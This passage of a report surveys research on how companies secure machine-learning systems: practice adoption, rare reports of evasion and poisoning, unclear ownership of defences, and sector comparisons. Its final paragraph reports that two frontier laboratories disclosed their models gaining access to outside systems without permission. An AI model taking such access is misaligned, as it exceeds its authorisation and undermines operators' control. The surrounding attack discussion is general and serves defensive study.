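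Technology companies reported complete adoption of the practices more often than other employers, and research organisations reported lower adoption overall. The gap for research organisations largely disappeared when Serban and colleagues excluded deployment practices, which a team that builds only prototypes may not need. A research team with a low score can therefore face little danger until somebody puts its prototype on the public internet.

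Adoption also rose with team size. Serban and colleagues suggest that larger teams can divide up the work or include people from more varied backgrounds. It rose with experience too, but teams with more than five years' experience had slightly more practices that they followed only partially or not at all. These teams started early and may not have heard of newer practices. Respondents in North America reported higher adoption than those elsewhere.

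These factors overlap. A technology company is more likely than a farm business to have a large and experienced team, so comparing one factor at a time cannot show which matters. The researchers advertised the survey through their contacts, social media and meetings for machine-learning enthusiasts, so people who care about good practice were probably more likely to answer. None of the 29 practices is specifically about stopping an attacker.

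The deployment practices tended to occur together. The correlation between monitoring deployed models and logging their predictions was 0.51, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the correlation between automated deployment and automatic rollback was the same. A customer who learns that a supplier does not log predictions therefore has some reason to doubt that it monitors its deployed models.

### Who sees attacks and who prepares for them

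Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners about attacks. Of these, 24 (17.3 per cent) said they had seen somebody circumvent an AI system or workflow. Most of the events they described were not clearly attacks on machine learning.

| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| An attack specific to machine learning | 5 |
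| A data breach | 6 |
| Another kind of attack, such as hijacked computers mining cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Too little to identify the attack | 9 |

Three of the five specific reports described evasion and two described poisoning. Two of the evasion reports concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that the errors were deliberate. That leaves as few as three deliberate attacks on machine learning among 139 respondents.

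In one unusually detailed report of poisoning, employees of a partner company hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. These employees had legitimate access, unlike the strangers on the internet who are usually the focus of discussions of poisoning. Having a second person label a sample of the same records might have exposed the sabotage.

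Grosse and colleagues then tested which factors predicted the number of protective measures in a respondent's organisation, from none to seven. The measures included documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. The table gives the p-value for each factor, which is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if no link existed.

| Factor | p-value |
|---|---|
| The respondent had seen a circumvention | 0.012 |
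| The respondent thought an attack likely in the next 12 months | 0.013 |
| "AI maturity" | 0.004 |
| Company size | No significant link |

Researchers usually call a link significant if p is below 0.05. A strict correction for testing four factors lowers that limit to 0.0125. The link with expected risk of attack just misses this limit, while the other two links meet it. The p-values also do not measure the size of the differences, so an organisation that had suffered a circumvention might have had one extra measure or four.

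In this survey, "AI maturity" means how far a company has got in putting models into production, from still evaluating possible uses to having run models for more than five years. It does not measure the quality of the development process, so a company could rate as mature even if its old classifier had never been checked. Companies with models in production did report more protective measures, perhaps because they had more to lose or more time to add them.

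The link between maturity and past attacks also has two possible explanations. A company may add protection after an attack, but a company with good monitoring will also notice attacks that others miss. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, so researchers would have to question the same companies again a year or two later.

Grosse and colleagues found that industry, company size and AI maturity did not predict who had seen a circumvention, and neither did anything else they tested. This is weak evidence that all organisations face the same risk. About 31 respondents worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees. About five of them would be expected to have seen a circumvention at the average rate, and two or three at half that rate, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

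The sample probably had a higher proportion of people who knew about attacks than the industry as a whole. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, including one for users of a toolbox that tests models against adversarial examples. Several people declined to take part because they felt they knew too little. However, up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, who had less opportunity to see an attack on a company.

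The findings about size contradict each other less than they seem to, because Serban and colleagues measured team size while Grosse and colleagues measured company size. A bank with 50,000 employees may have only three people working on machine learning. The two surveys also measured different things, and a team can have excellent version control but no plan for an attack.

### Why teams leave models unprotected

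Interviews explain the reasons better than surveys do. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers hired through Upwork, a freelancing website. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence against it. Freelancers may differ from permanent staff, and Mink and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to everyone. But the job advertisement did not mention security, so the study avoided attracting mainly people interested in the subject.

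Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022). Thirteen mentioned ordinary defences such as passwords or encryption, and the other two mentioned no defences. Eight of the thirteen also mentioned something that makes attacks on a model harder, though their companies often used it for another purpose. For example, three had people check the data to improve its quality, without thinking of this as protection against poisoning.

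Mink and colleagues found that companies had not clearly assigned responsibility for defending models, and that machine-learning and security teams hardly communicated. Four of Bieringer's 15 interviewees said someone else was responsible, with one naming "other teams" and another the client. At the attachment company, the data scientists might assume that the mail administrators block dangerous files, while the administrators installed the classifier because they could not recognise those files themselves.

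A company can also pass the responsibility to its supplier. Ten of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed relied on machine learning that another company ran as a service. One respondent said of these services, "We expect them to provide these robust algorithms and platforms." Many security analysts likewise assumed that the developers of popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch had already made them resistant to attacks on models. This is reasonable to expect of ordinary software from a large company, but a library's developers cannot know who supplied a user's training data.

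Incentives mostly favoured accuracy. When Bieringer and colleagues asked which goals were on their companies' checklists for AI, 13 of the 14 who answered named performance and 6 named security. Mink's interviewees said they learned what their projects, employers and clients required, which almost never included attacks on models. One interviewee had taken privacy and security courses only "to convince the big clients". Clients therefore have some power to change what suppliers learn. If a large client asked how a supplier would detect poisoned data, the supplier would have to find out.

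Only one interviewee, a defence contractor, had been assigned work that explicitly covered such attacks. The contractor said of them, "we see it all the time", but had to explain to data suppliers that they were real. Another interviewee had worked on radar for a defence contractor yet considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields", so working in a sensitive sector evidently does not guarantee that a developer thinks about attackers.

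Lack of training is the most obvious cause, though perhaps not the most important. In Mink's study, employers' security courses covered passwords, phishing and access to data, and no interviewee had come across attacks on models in an online course. A data scientist and manager at a bank had learned about them from podcasts, and three interviewees had covered the subject at university. Those three could each name at least one threat, but none could describe a specific way to protect a model or its data.

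Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed practitioners online and found fairly low awareness of security and privacy threats. (Later papers report either 83 or 72 participants.) Awareness rose with years of machine-learning experience but was not related to academic level or field of work.

In Grosse's survey of 139 practitioners, the 40 who said they knew about attacks on machine learning reported more protective measures (p = 0.0024). However, respondents judged their own knowledge, and some may have learned about attacks by working at a company that already had many protective measures. Training achieves little if the trained employee has no authority to delay a release, so an employer should assign an owner for each model's security before sending the whole team on a course.

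Many practitioners doubted that anyone would attack them. Seven of Bieringer's 15 interviewees questioned attackers' motives or abilities. One, who worked on a product that let users upload images, said poisoning was "not really a concern" because the company had not seen much of it. That reasoning works only if the company would notice an attack, but none of the people Mink's group interviewed monitored their models for attacks.

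Some practitioners had better grounds for their doubts. In the survey of 139 people, the most common reason for calling poisoning irrelevant (coded 14 times) was that outsiders could not reach the training data. A later survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues supports this, finding that companies often restrict access to their training data and models, while academic research tends to give attackers more access than they would have in practice. Companies with longer experience of running models also tended to use less public data.

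A hospital that trains a model only on its own records has little need to guard against poisoned web pages. If researchers only count defences, they will rate the hospital below a company that trains on public images and needs them all. But the hospital still depends on its staff and contractors, as the sabotaged labels show. Restricting the dataset also doesn't protect the libraries that process it.

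### Newer figures

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, the most recent study of practitioners. They recruited some through their university's alumni network and the others with posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so the study is less current than its date suggests. Five of the 12 said they had encountered security vulnerabilities while working on machine-learning projects.

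The professionals' concern about attacks was linked to a background in security (p = 0.017 and 0.035 on two measures), but not significantly to a background in machine learning (p = 0.101 and 0.056). With 12 people, one different answer could change which of these results are significant. Kakkad and colleagues ran six such tests, and only the link with experience or education in privacy would remain significant under a strict correction for multiple tests. They also report that about 95 per cent of the 12 had worked with machine-learning algorithms, which is impossible in a group of that size.

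In the academic half of the study, 15 students, most of them specialists in information security, tried two security puzzles. In the harder one, they had to poison the data of a bakery's chatbot so that it misclassified a product. Nine students had already learned about attacks on websites from such puzzles, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning that way. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. This suggests that practical exercises can interest security students, although the researchers did not test whether the students later built safer systems.

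Some newer evidence comes from AI vendors' disclosure policies, which do not depend on what employees remember or admit. Piao's group found that few of the vendors it examined mentioned AI flaws in these policies, so the habit of leaving attacks on models to somebody else persisted in August 2025. It may have become less common, but there is no 2020 count of the same companies' policies for comparison.

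Commercial surveys tend to cover other topics. For example, Cycode, which sells security software, cites figures on unapproved AI use, but these do not show whether companies check training data or keep logs.

Older surveys also miss firms that build a product entirely on another company's language model, which are now common. Grosse and colleagues, for example, surveyed 271 practitioners but did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. That exclusion was sensible for a study of access to models and training data, but it left out these firms.

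### Comparing kinds of organisation

Together, the studies support only a rough comparison between kinds of organisation. Membership inference, which appears in the table, means using a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

| Kind of organisation | Findings | Main gap in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups and small firms | Ordinary defences are common; 6 of 14 interviewees named security as a company goal for AI | Nobody put the same interview questions to large firms |
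| Large firms | More ready to assign staff; no significant link between size and number of protective measures | Some refuse to take part |
| Banks and healthcare | Healthcare workers were not significantly more worried about membership inference than others | No separate figures for protection |
| Public bodies | Three of four gave no satisfactory answer about protection | Too few took part |
| Frontier AI laboratories | No separate results | No survey here includes them as a group |

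Refusals to take part in research may distort the picture of large firms. Bieringer and colleagues approached two multinational companies, and both declined after an internal risk assessment. A company might refuse to hide weak protection, or because it has strict rules about talking to outsiders, which are a sign of caution. The researchers then turned to start-ups, where they could speak directly to decision-makers. Their sample was small even for an interview study, because seven of the 15 interviewees worked at three companies.

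Organisations in regulated sectors are not obviously more mature than others. Siva Kumar and colleagues quote a bank that wanted to protect the client and employee information in its models but had no plan for doing so. In Grosse's survey of 139 people, the 18 healthcare workers handled some of the most sensitive data, yet their concern about membership inference did not differ significantly from that of other respondents (p = 0.7). Grosse and colleagues warn that the sample may have been too small to reveal a real difference. Concern is also a poor measure of protection, since a hospital with strict controls has less reason to worry.

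Security companies differ more clearly from the rest. The 15 respondents who worked in IT security were significantly more concerned than the others about backdoors (p = 0.002), evasion (p = 0.02) and membership inference (p = 0.026). Like the defence contractor, they regularly face criminals. Even so, of the four people from cybersecurity firms whom Bieringer's group interviewed, one designed systems with known attacks in mind, while another could not yet imagine how evasion would work in real life.

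Public bodies are the hardest to judge after the frontier laboratories. Four took part in the 2020 interviews, but three did not answer the question about protection, perhaps because the information was confidential or because they had nothing to report. Serban's survey also included government organisations, but it asked about engineering practice in general.

Public evidence about frontier laboratories comes mainly from their own reports and from publicly known incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many specialists in attacks on models, yet in 2026 both disclosed that their models had gained access to outside systems without permission. These cases show that expertise and money do not prevent serious failures, but they cannot establish whether such laboratories are better protected than banks or start-ups, because those organisations might never notice a similar incident.
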